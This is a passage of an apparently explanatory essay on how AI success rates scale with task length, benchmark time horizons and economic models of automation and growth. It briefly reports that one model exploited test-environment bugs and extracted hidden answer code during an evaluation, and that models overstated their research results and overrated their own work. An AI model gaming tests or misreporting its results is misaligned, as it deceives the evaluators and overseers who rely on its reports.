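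For a job of fixed length, the success rate rises over several halvings of the error rate rather than in a single jump. A machine with a 2.5% chance of error per step completes the 100-step job 8% of the time, and the next three halvings raise that to 28%, 53% and 73%. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% takes about four and a half halvings. If each took four months, the rise would be continuous and take about a year and a half.

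Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) distinguish two patterns in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. In a crashing wave, a slightly better model starts to succeed at tasks of a length that earlier models nearly always failed, but it still fails at much longer tasks. In a rising tide, models improve by similar amounts at tasks of every length, and workers are less likely to be taken by surprise.

### When mistakes do not multiply

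The arithmetic fails if the machine can catch and fix its mistakes. Suppose 5% of steps go wrong, but the machine fixes four out of five of those mistakes. Only 1% of steps then stay wrong, so it completes 37% of the 100-step jobs instead of 0.6%. If it fixes 49 out of 50, it completes 90%. Checking can therefore improve the result as much as making fewer mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes most of the recent gains in software work to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

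Repairing a mistake requires some sign that a step has gone wrong. Programmers get that sign when they run their code and a test fails. A scientist who has picked a poor research question may get no sign for months, and by then many later steps depend on the choice.

Mistakes may also cluster in particular tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, usually has a model attempt each task six times. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have produced six identical results, so GPT-5's success depended mostly on the task.

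When a job requires every step to be done correctly, one hard step can limit how often a machine completes it. A machine that does 99 steps perfectly but gets the remaining one right only 40% of the time completes 40% of the jobs, and work on the easy steps cannot raise that rate. An AI-complete step would be an extreme case, keeping the completion rate at zero until a machine could do it.

### Time horizons on software tasks

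METR measures progress by the length of task that an AI agent can complete, where an agent is a model with tools that let it act over many steps. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, T. (For some tasks it has only an expert's estimate.) It then fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

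P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β log T))

α sets the height of the curve. The slope, β, is negative because agents do worse on longer tasks. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, where α + β log T = 0. METR also reports an 80% horizon. Both horizons measure difficulty by how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

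In 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress then accelerated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months earlier.

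That is a large step, but it is well short of the ten years' progress that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. At one doubling every seven months, going from five hours to 12 should take about nine months, so the result came roughly six months early. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even at 66 hours the model would have been only about two years ahead of the old trend.

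METR had to add much longer tasks to measure the models of autumn 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons now double every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Growth has sped up, but none of these figures shows a sudden jump.

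The choice of success rate affects how sudden progress seems. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at four hours and 49 minutes, well above earlier models, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as before. Willison (2026), a software developer, had the impression that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had become "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", which opened up many harder coding problems. A programmer who could discard failed attempts might well have felt a jump when those models came out, while one who needed code to work four times out of five might have noticed little change.

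### Why the horizons need care

Long tasks are expensive to build and time, so METR has never had many of them. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks covered the range between one and four hours, where the best models made their progress in 2025. By spring 2026 the shortage was in longer tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only five tasks of 16 hours or more among the 228 in METR's suite at the time, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

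Cheating created a larger uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

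A horizon of a working week also doesn't mean the model can do an employee's work for a week. METR compares models with people new to a project, such as a freelancer on the first day, because its tasks require no knowledge of earlier conversations or of a company's existing code. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

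METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, although it found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined. Suppose one field's horizon is a thousand times shorter than another's and both double every 3.6 months. The field with the shorter horizon needs about ten doublings, or three years, to reach the other's current level. Even with ability growing at the same rate in both fields, machines could do tasks that take a person a working week about three years later in one than in the other.

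### A flatter curve for ordinary work

Mertens and colleagues at MIT tested a much wider range of work. They started from 18,786 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 picked out the 11,768 where a language model could save at least a tenth of the worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of the tasks, each about 150 words long. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks, with answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

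People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, 8 meant that it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 meant that it was better than an average worker's. Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, about half scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The best models of mid-2024 gave acceptable answers on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 the figure was above 70%.

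Task length had little effect on the success rate. In the pooled results, making a task ten times as long would reduce the success rate from 60% to about 53%. Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of length from zero in half of the 22 groups of occupations they studied. When they fitted the same kind of curve to METR's original data, the slope was four times as steep as in their pooled results, so the same increase in length would reduce the success rate from 60% to about 34%.

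Newer models beat older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, and in most kinds of work. A general ability that arrived all at once should also raise performance across unrelated tasks, but within a single generation of models. In this survey the gains were gradual, at about 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and quarterly estimates stayed reasonably close to a straight line.

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for why their curve is so much flatter than METR's. Dropping METR's shortest tasks hardly changed the slope of METR's curve. Workers may have misjudged how long the tasks take, but the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Curves for individual models were mostly as flat as the pooled curve. The team suspects that the kind of task matters more, since METR's tasks have definite right answers and theirs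 often don't.

One model of how AI success rates fall with task length counts a task's critical actions, where a single error makes the whole task fail, and assumes that an AI system can get through some number of them before making such an error. Success rates fall steeply if longer tasks have many more critical actions, and slowly if they don't. A task may take a person ten hours because there is a lot to read, without having many more critical actions than a shorter task.

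Subject matter alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the slope for computing and mathematical jobs was about the same as for the whole sample. The form of the answer may matter more. METR's agents often have to write a working program, which one wrong line can break. Each survey task required a single written answer of at most 700 words, and a manager may accept a memo with one weak paragraph.

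### How a flat curve produces a short doubling time

Mertens and colleagues also calculated a doubling time of only 2.7 months. That seems shorter than METR's latest figure, yet the Mertens data contain no cliff. An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. If the success rate falls by two percentage points each time a task doubles in length, a new model that is two points better at everything can do tasks twice as long at the same success rate.

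| Length of task | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 62% | 64% |
| 2 hours | 60% | 62% |
| 4 hours | 58% | 60% |

The task length at which the model succeeds 60% of the time has doubled, from two hours for the old model to four for the new one. But an employer with a hundred tasks of any one length gets only two more of them done with the new model. If success rates fell with task length as steeply as in the curve fitted to METR's data, a doubling near the 60% mark would require a gain of about eight percentage points on tasks of a given length.

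With the slope that Mertens and colleagues found, raising the success rate by about two percentage points near the 60% mark doubles the task length, so a gain of 8 to 10 points a year amounts to four or five doublings. If the curve were almost level, a tiny improvement would double the length almost at once while automating practically nothing. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. Failure rates in their data halve only every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

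If the trend continues, models will give acceptable answers on 88% to 97% of the tasks in the survey by 2030, depending on task length. The projected range is 85% to 96% for answers at least as good as an average worker's, with success close to 100% around 2035. Mertens and colleagues regard these figures as an upper bound, because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power as they have. Still, the projection implies that models will eventually be able to do nearly all text-based work. A gradual rise in ability across nearly all tasks could bring many occupations close to full automation at about the same time, without any single advance triggering it.

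The survey covers only tasks that a model can answer in text, with all the necessary information supplied. It therefore leaves out much of what makes up a job, such as finding a missing file, operating other software or talking to a client over several days. The newest models in the sample date from August 2025, so the survey does not directly measure what later models can do.

The success rates are also measured on single answers. Suppose a job consists of twenty such tasks, all of which must be acceptable, and nobody corrects the mistakes. With a 70% success rate on each task, a machine would complete fewer than one job in a thousand. At 88% and 97%, the low and high ends of the 2030 projection, it would complete 8% and 54% of jobs. Steady improvement on tasks could therefore lead to a sudden jump in the automation of whole jobs if people stopped correcting the mistakes. How realistic that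 is depends on whether errors on real projects multiply in this way.

### Results from real research work

AI companies now use agents for their own research, where the tasks are less tidy than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, when given tasks that would take a person two to four hours, completed 23% without help in March and 46% in October. This rise of 23 percentage points in seven months is roughly four times as fast as the pace in the MIT survey, though on a much narrower range of work.

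Some of the change may come from which tasks researchers chose to give agents. Researchers may assign harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide part of the progress. They may also learn which tasks suit agents, which would exaggerate the progress.

Results differed widely between tasks at the same company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for inference (running a trained model). The average of 46% doesn't show that the first kind of work is close to automation and the second is not.

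These success rates are also far below what METR's horizons might suggest. If the best models have an even chance at a task that takes a working week, they should do much better than 46% on tasks of two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

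Naam is right that people shouldn't use METR's chart to predict the length of tasks an agent can complete in a real laboratory. But a ratio of lengths can exaggerate the difference in performance, for the same reason that a flat curve shortens the doubling time. With a slope like the one in the MIT survey, a 33-fold difference in length would correspond to success rates of 80% and about 73%. With the slope fitted to METR's data, the rates would be 80% and about 44%. Judging how much less useful the agents are in practice therefore requires the success rates as well as the lengths.

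Models have done worse on tests that require new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method to match a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

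METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, though two had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

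### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on complete paid projects. According to Epoch AI, it contains 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours. The projects include architectural drawings, animated advertisements, data analysis and games. Three evaluators compare each result with the professional's version and decide by majority whether it meets the same standard. The evaluators agree 94.4% of the time, according to Scale Labs, whose parent company built the index with the Center for AI Safety.

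When the index came out, the best agent completed six projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 completed 38, or 15.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Some of the rise came from a better setup. The testers gave the newer agents a full desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work, because agents tended to overrate their own work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the others had $50, because it costs more to run.

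Agents' success rate was flat or rose slightly on projects that took professionals longer, so the Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons don't suit this kind of work. The agents couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game. In minutes, they finished other work that would take a person hours, including some digital art and programming.

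The results of these projects can also be hard to check. For a job that required a 3D model of a bathroom, GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture from an image generator, but its model was crude and untextured. A reviewer had to open the model to see this. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge in place of human judges, the AI judge estimated that GPT-5.5 completed 17.9% of the projects, nearly three times the human judges' estimate. An agent that checks its own work won't fix many mistakes if it can't recognise them.

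### Whether a project is more than its tasks

One explanation for why AI does well on tasks but poorly on projects is that a project also requires someone to work out what the client really wants, keep the parts consistent with each other and abandon a plan that isn't working. A self-contained test question requires little of this. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation well, though it covered only two questions. The agents completed the engineering but produced research that the original researchers rejected.

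A low score on whole projects doesn't prove that they require more than the ability to do each task. If a project had ten tasks and an agent did each of them acceptably 83% of the time, it would complete about 16% of projects, almost exactly Fable 5's score. Compounding errors on individual tasks would be enough to explain that result. But longer projects should then fail more often, since they usually contain more tasks, and on the Remote Labor Index they didn't.

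Missing skills better explain many of those failures. An agent that can't operate three-dimensional design software will fail both a two-hour design job and a forty-hour one. Each project is still a bundle of tasks, but the agent can't do one of them. Developers can work on such skills separately, so machines would take over one kind of project after another. OpenAI's figures of 79% and 25% fit this pattern too.

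Judgment might be different, because nearly every large project needs it. If agents fail at research mainly because they can't tell a good result from a poor one, a single improvement in judgment could quickly raise their success on many projects. That would be closer to the jump in the original argument than anything in the surveys or software tests. But judgment may also consist of many separate skills, and learning to judge a scientific result may do little to help an agent judge a bathroom design.

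Success rates near zero can't show whether ability is rising steadily or in jumps. A machine that gets 90% of steps right completes a 100-step job about three times in 100,000, and one that gets 95% right completes it about 600 times in 100,000. Both would probably score zero on a test with a few dozen projects, although the second makes half as many mistakes. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful, but they could still learn whether the designs were improving by also scoring parts of each one, such as whether its question is sensible and whether its scoring would detect cheating.

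## How the last human tasks limit output

Even if machines take over tasks at a steady pace, output can rise slowly for years and then surge, because people move to whatever work is left. Suppose a firm's product requires 100 tasks, each taking one person an hour, so 100 people make one product an hour. When machines can do 50 of the tasks in any quantity, the 100 people share the other 50 and the firm makes two products an hour. When machines can do 90 tasks, it makes ten, and when they can do 99, everyone works on the last task and the firm makes 100.

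If a product needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and machines can do a fraction f of them in unlimited quantity, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). The factor is 2 at f = 0.5, 10 at f = 0.9 and 100 at f = 0.99. Automating the first percentage point of the work raises output by about 1%, but going from 98% to 99% automation doubles it.

Suppose machines take over ten more of the firm's tasks every year. Although the pace of automation is constant, output grows faster each year, by 11% in the first year, 20% in the fifth and 100% in the ninth. In the tenth year machines take over the last ten tasks, so people no longer limit output and the formula no longer has a finite value.

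The surge depends on the human share reaching zero. If machines instead took over half of the remaining tasks every ten years, output would double every ten years, or grow about 7% a year, and would never surge. A forecaster who knows only that machines do 90% of the tasks cannot tell which path the economy is on.

### When tasks can partly replace each other

Few products require tasks in exactly fixed proportions. A newspaper with unlimited fact-checking and few reporters can get somewhat more out of each report, though it can't fill its pages without reporting. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, s. At s = 0, the proportions are fixed. Between 0 and 1, more of one task partly makes up for a shortage of another, but the scarce task still limits total output.

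Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use a standard formula to combine the tasks:

Y = A × [average of y^((s−1)/s) over all tasks]^(s/(s−1))

Y is total output, A is overall productivity and y is the amount of each task. When s is below 1, the exponent (s−1)/s is negative, so a task that machines do in unlimited quantity contributes zero to the average. That leaves the fraction 1 − f that people do. If L people spread themselves evenly over those tasks, each task gets L/(1 − f) of them, and the formula simplifies to

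Y = A × L × (1 − f)^(−1/(1−s))

Without any automation, output would be A × L, so the last factor is the gain from automation.

| Share of tasks machines do | s = 0 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The gain is larger at higher elasticities because unlimited machine work does more to make up for the scarce human work. The table also shows that at 99% automation, economists who disagree only about whether s is 0.3 or 2/3 would make forecasts of the gain that differ by a factor of about 1,400.

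### If people cannot move

These gains assume that people can move freely to the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate that if people stay where they are, the exponent shrinks from 1/(1−s) to s/(1−s). With fixed proportions, the exponent is zero, so automation adds nothing to output. The firm with 100 tasks would still have one person on each human task and make one product an hour, while the people whom machines replaced would have nothing to do. At s = 0.3, automating 95% of tasks raises output 3.6-fold if nobody moves and 72-fold if everyone can.

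Jones and Tonetti also apply the smaller exponent to shares of gross domestic product (GDP). Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software would add about 2% to GDP at s = 0.5, and less at 0.3, the value they prefer. They then suppose that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP. Unlimited productivity in all of that work would add only about 19% to GDP at s = 0.3 (they give 18%).

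This is a surprisingly small gain from unlimited thinking, but it leaves out anything the displaced workers might do next. In an economy where people did all the work, automating a third of the tasks and letting people move to the rest would raise output by 78% at the same elasticity. An accountant can't become an electrician in a month, so the real gain would probably start near the lower figure and grow as people retrained. Output would therefore rise more gradually, even if the machines' ability had jumped.

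### If machines are scarce

The formulas also assume unlimited machine work. Korinek and Suh drop this assumption in a model with K machines and L people, in which a machine does as much as a person on any task it can do. As automation spreads, the machines are spread over more tasks and the people over fewer. When the fraction of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K + L), each automated task has as many machines as each remaining task has people. Beyond this threshold people are no scarcer than machines, so some people return to work alongside machines on automated tasks, and a person earns only what a machine earns.

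With equal numbers of machines and people, the threshold is 50%. With ten machines per person, it is 10/11, or about 91%. The threshold does not depend on the elasticity of substitution.

Output in this model cannot exceed A × (K + L), the amount that machines and people could produce together if both could do every task. Full automation therefore only doubles output when machines and people are equally numerous, and raises it elevenfold when there are ten machines per person. In the second case, output already reaches its maximum at the threshold, so automating the last 9% of tasks adds nothing until someone builds more machines, although it would matter most if machines were unlimited.

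Wages can fall steeply before machines can do everything. With ten machines per person and s = 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks. By the time machines can do 91%, wages have fallen about 85% from that peak, back to their level before any automation. If machines took over one percentage point of tasks each month, the fall would take about eight months.

In practice, high returns would encourage people to build more machines, which would make human labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh simulate this race between automation and investment, starting from an economy in which machines do 61% of tasks. In one scenario, machines can do every task within five years, and wages collapse after about three. In another, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but a long tail of tasks remains for people. Wages also collapse in this scenario, but they recover around the ninth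 year, once investment has caught up. A collapse in wages would therefore be poor evidence that full automation was close.

They also find a true discontinuity at full automation. If investors could add machines instantly, wages would keep rising as automation approached 100%, because the few tasks left for people would limit total output. Once machines could do the last of these tasks, wages would immediately drop to the rental price of a machine.

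### When people stop being essential

In *Automation, Partial and Full*, Growiec (2021) examines this last step in a smaller model, where a task consists of two subtasks and requires both. People and machines can replace each other in any subtask that machines can do.

If machines can do only one of the two subtasks, better machines make people more valuable. Eventually everyone works on the other subtask, and people's share of income rises towards 100%. Output approaches a ceiling that depends on how much work people can do, however good the machines become. If machines can do both subtasks, output grows as fast as the machines improve. People's share of income falls towards zero, and if machines can replace them perfectly, their wages stop rising. When Growiec lets people choose how much to work, they work more in the first case and less in the second, and they eventually stop working if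 machines are perfect replacements.

Economists call two inputs complements when more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes when one can replace the other. In Growiec's model, people switch from complements of machines to substitutes when machines can do the last subtask and are productive enough for employers to use them for it. The model predicts that each new machine raises wages before the switch, so even decades of such increases are no reason to expect wages to keep rising after it.

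Growiec's example is photography. Kodak automated part of its work for decades and employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, while Instagram had a founding team of fifteen and sold for over a billion dollars two years after it was founded. The comparison exaggerates the effect of automation, because Kodak made film and cameras, which Instagram did not. Phone makers took over much of that work, and they employ many people.

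In Growiec's equations, the growth of output changes abruptly at certain points as machines accumulate, but its level does not. Output can jump, however, if machines become able to do the last subtask when there are already more of them than the other subtask can use. Suppose each product needs one worker, human or machine, on each of two subtasks, and a firm has ten people and 90 machines. While only people can do the second subtask, the firm makes ten products and 80 machines stand idle. Once machines can do both, 50 workers can do each subtask and the firm makes 50 products. With ten machines instead of 90, it would make ten products both before and after the change.

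Hardly anyone would buy 80 machines and leave them idle. But computers are general-purpose, so one that has been running AI on low-value work can switch to a newly automated task almost at once. A large stock of such computers could turn a small gain in AI ability into a jump in output.

### How quickly the tasks might go

These models take the pace of automation as given. Open Philanthropy, which measures takeoff from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, also estimates that pace. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, assumes that the share of tasks AI can do rises with the "effective compute" in the largest training run. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with software efficiency.

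Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do 100% of cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20%, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The evidence is indirect. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training its predecessor, GPT-2, and he guesses that going from 20% to 100% might take two more improvements of that size, or about 100,000 times as much compute. Comparisons of brain size and ability in humans and animals suggest only about 100 times as much. But these comparisons are based on a single scale of intelligence, so they don't account for the possibility that AI is far better at some tasks than at others.

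He then estimates how long it would take to cross the gap:

- In a simple calculation that leaves out AI's help with research, effective compute grows about tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years.
- In his full model, where AI speeds up research on chips and software as it takes over tasks, his best-guess inputs give about five years.
- When he varies the uncertain inputs, the median is about three years. One simulation in ten takes less than 0.8 years and one in ten takes more than 12.5.

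None of this requires a jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down. Davidson's model is not evidence *against* a jump either, because he assumed that the share of tasks AI can perform rises smoothly with compute. He allowed for jumps separately when he adjusted the results by hand, and his median estimate stayed at three years.

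The three years also refer to what AI could readily do, meaning that using it would be profitable and firms could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritized it. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff*, a forum post on the same work, Davidson expects actual use of AI to take about ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to over 95%, provided that AI does what people intend.

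For output, Davidson uses an elasticity equivalent to s = 2/3. Automating half of all tasks then raises GDP between twofold (if AI only matches the people it replaces) and eightfold (if AI work is unlimited). But he assumes that equipment and buildings do some tasks that neither people nor AI can do. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI without additional equipment would raise GDP only about sixfold.

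### Stopping short of 100%

Davidson's model assumes that AI eventually does every cognitive task. Law or custom might prevent this. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* gives the example of DoNotPay, a startup that dropped its plan to have an AI feed instructions to a lawyer in court after state bar associations threatened criminal charges. The paper reruns Davidson's model with a ceiling on the share of tasks that AI can ever take over. Automation proceeds as before until it reaches the ceiling, then stops permanently.

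| Ceiling on automation | Years with growth of 10% or more | Peak growth of world output per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 6% |
| 40% | 2044–2049 | 12% |
| 60% | 2038–2048 | 23% |
| 80% | 2038–2052 | 44% |
| 90% | 2038–2072 | 60% |
| 95% | 2037–2084 | 71% |
| 99% | 2037–2100 | 81% |
| 100% | From 2037, without end | 85% |

Lowering the maximum share of tasks that can be automated from 100% to 99% hardly affects peak growth, but rapid growth then eventually ends. The likely reason is that, under the simple formula with Davidson's elasticity, automating 99% of tasks allows output to rise up to a millionfold before the human tasks stop it. Even at 81% growth a year, that would take more than two decades. Automating 20% of tasks allows output to rise less than twofold. Once automation has stopped and output has caught up, growth falls to the rate at which the slowest task improves.

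In another set of simulations, AI can eventually do everything, but some tasks need much more computing power than Davidson assumed. If 10% of tasks need up to a thousand times more, full automation arrives six years after growth first reaches 10%. If half of the tasks need up to a billion times more, it arrives 41 years after. In some of the simulations, growth is fastest before AI can do the last tasks, especially when those tasks are few but very hard. Output can therefore surge years before full automation.

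The dates and growth rates depend on Davidson's guesses from 2023, so they should not be taken as forecasts. The comparison between ceilings is more useful because only the ceiling differs from row to row. It shows that partial automation can be enough to cause a surge if machines take over tasks quickly and the elasticity is not too low.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti expect much slower growth from a similar kind of model. They call the remaining human tasks "weak links", because a chain can hold no more than its weakest link can. They point out that the share of US business income paid for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power became far more plentiful. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have used so much more of it that its share rose. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for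 a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Charles Jones similarly notes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

Jones and Tonetti simulate the future in two ways. If AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy starts to improve as the computer industry has, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (An infinite income only means that the model has stopped being realistic.)

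Each version has two cases, one where machines eventually do every task and one where people always keep 3% of them. In the slower version, the growth paths of the two cases are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Growth eventually explodes if the last 3% can be automated and fades if it can't, but economic statistics would not show which case applies until machines had taken over nearly all the other tasks.

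The historical estimates are shaky. To measure automation since 1950, Jones and Tonetti asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took over each one. In their main estimate, machines in US business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was half as fast as the tool reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

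Critics also dispute how quickly the weak links will disappear. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor, who had heard Jones speak, expects automation to come earlier than Jones does, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to the weight economists give weak links. That gap can be large under the formula, since Jones and Tonetti use s = 0.3 and Davidson uses the equivalent of 2/3. Both values are extrapolated from economies in which people still did much of the work, so neither is strong evidence about the elasticity when machines do 99% of it.

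Weak links can also make output fall suddenly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) warns that damage to a single link can be very costly. For example, someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system long before AI had automated enough of the economy to make it much richer.

### When quality multiplies

The quality of human work can limit output as well as the quantity. The space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, despite the excellence of its other parts. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on the idea that one failure can ruin the whole product. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives everyday examples, such as a cook who follows most but not all of the steps of a recipe or a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

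In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. The qualities of these tasks multiply together, as success rates do over the steps of a long job. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

Suppose a worker has nine hours for three tasks, and each hour spent on a task adds 0.1 to its quality. Overall quality is the three task qualities multiplied together, so in this hypothetical case three hours on each task gives 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. If a machine takes over one task and does it only as well as the worker did, the worker can spend four and a half hours on each of the others. Overall quality then more than doubles, to 0.3 × 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.061.

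Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' incomes can rise under partial automation, because machines increase the value of the tasks left to people. They conclude that indices based on the share of a job's tasks that AI can do will exaggerate how many people AI displaces. They also find that employers may need to automate several tasks together, even when machines improve smoothly, because automating one task changes the return from automating the others. The number of automated tasks could then rise suddenly.

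### Karnofsky's 99% objection

Holden Karnofsky has argued in a series of essays that AI could make this the most important century in history by automating science and technology. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he says the series' greatest weakness is that AI might automate 99% of what scientific progress requires and still have far less effect than AI that automates all of it. For example, AI might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but be unable to get regulatory approval for them.

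The simplest formula, in which 99% automation raises output a hundredfold, assumes that people can speed up the last 1% by moving to it. Some scientific delays are waiting times that extra people can't shorten. Suppose a project takes 60 days of thinking and 40 days of waiting for cells to grow. Machines that think instantly would cut it from 100 days to 40, making it only two and a half times as fast, even if the waiting involves almost no paid work. A laboratory could run more projects at once, but this helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last. To make a project a hundred times as fast, automation has to remove 99% of its *elapsed time*, and automating 99% of its tasks or wage bill may remove much less.

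Karnofsky accepts that his conclusions require extreme automation but argues that it need not extend to the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to develop better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, since these could supply the energy and materials to build more of themselves. This smaller set of activities contains fewer tasks that need people. But experiments, construction and permits in these physical industries all take time, and Karnofsky says he has not shown how AI would avoid such delays.

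Davidson used to give more weight to the worry that AI might automate 90% of tasks but not the last 10%. He now thinks that AI able to do 90% of cognitive tasks would speed up AI research and attract so much investment that the last 10% would follow soon. This argument is persuasive if better AI could do the remaining tasks, but much less so if humans keep those tasks because the law requires it or because people prefer a human judge or priest.

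The ceiling experiment addresses that case better because it produces decades of rapid growth even when human tasks remain forever. A later model by Davidson and colleagues supports this result. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), it allows growth to become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Karnofsky's objection therefore does not rule out a surge. It is strongest against a permanent explosion, and against a surge in fields where progress depends on waiting.

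Automating all cognitive work would still leave physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines when people would keep some of it. If computing power is finite, people may keep an essential physical task because automating it would take a very large amount of computing power. If computing power grows without limit, they keep such a task only if no amount of computing could automate it. An economy could therefore fully automate cognitive work and still depend on people for physical work, such as electrical repairs.

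### Jumps and steep curves

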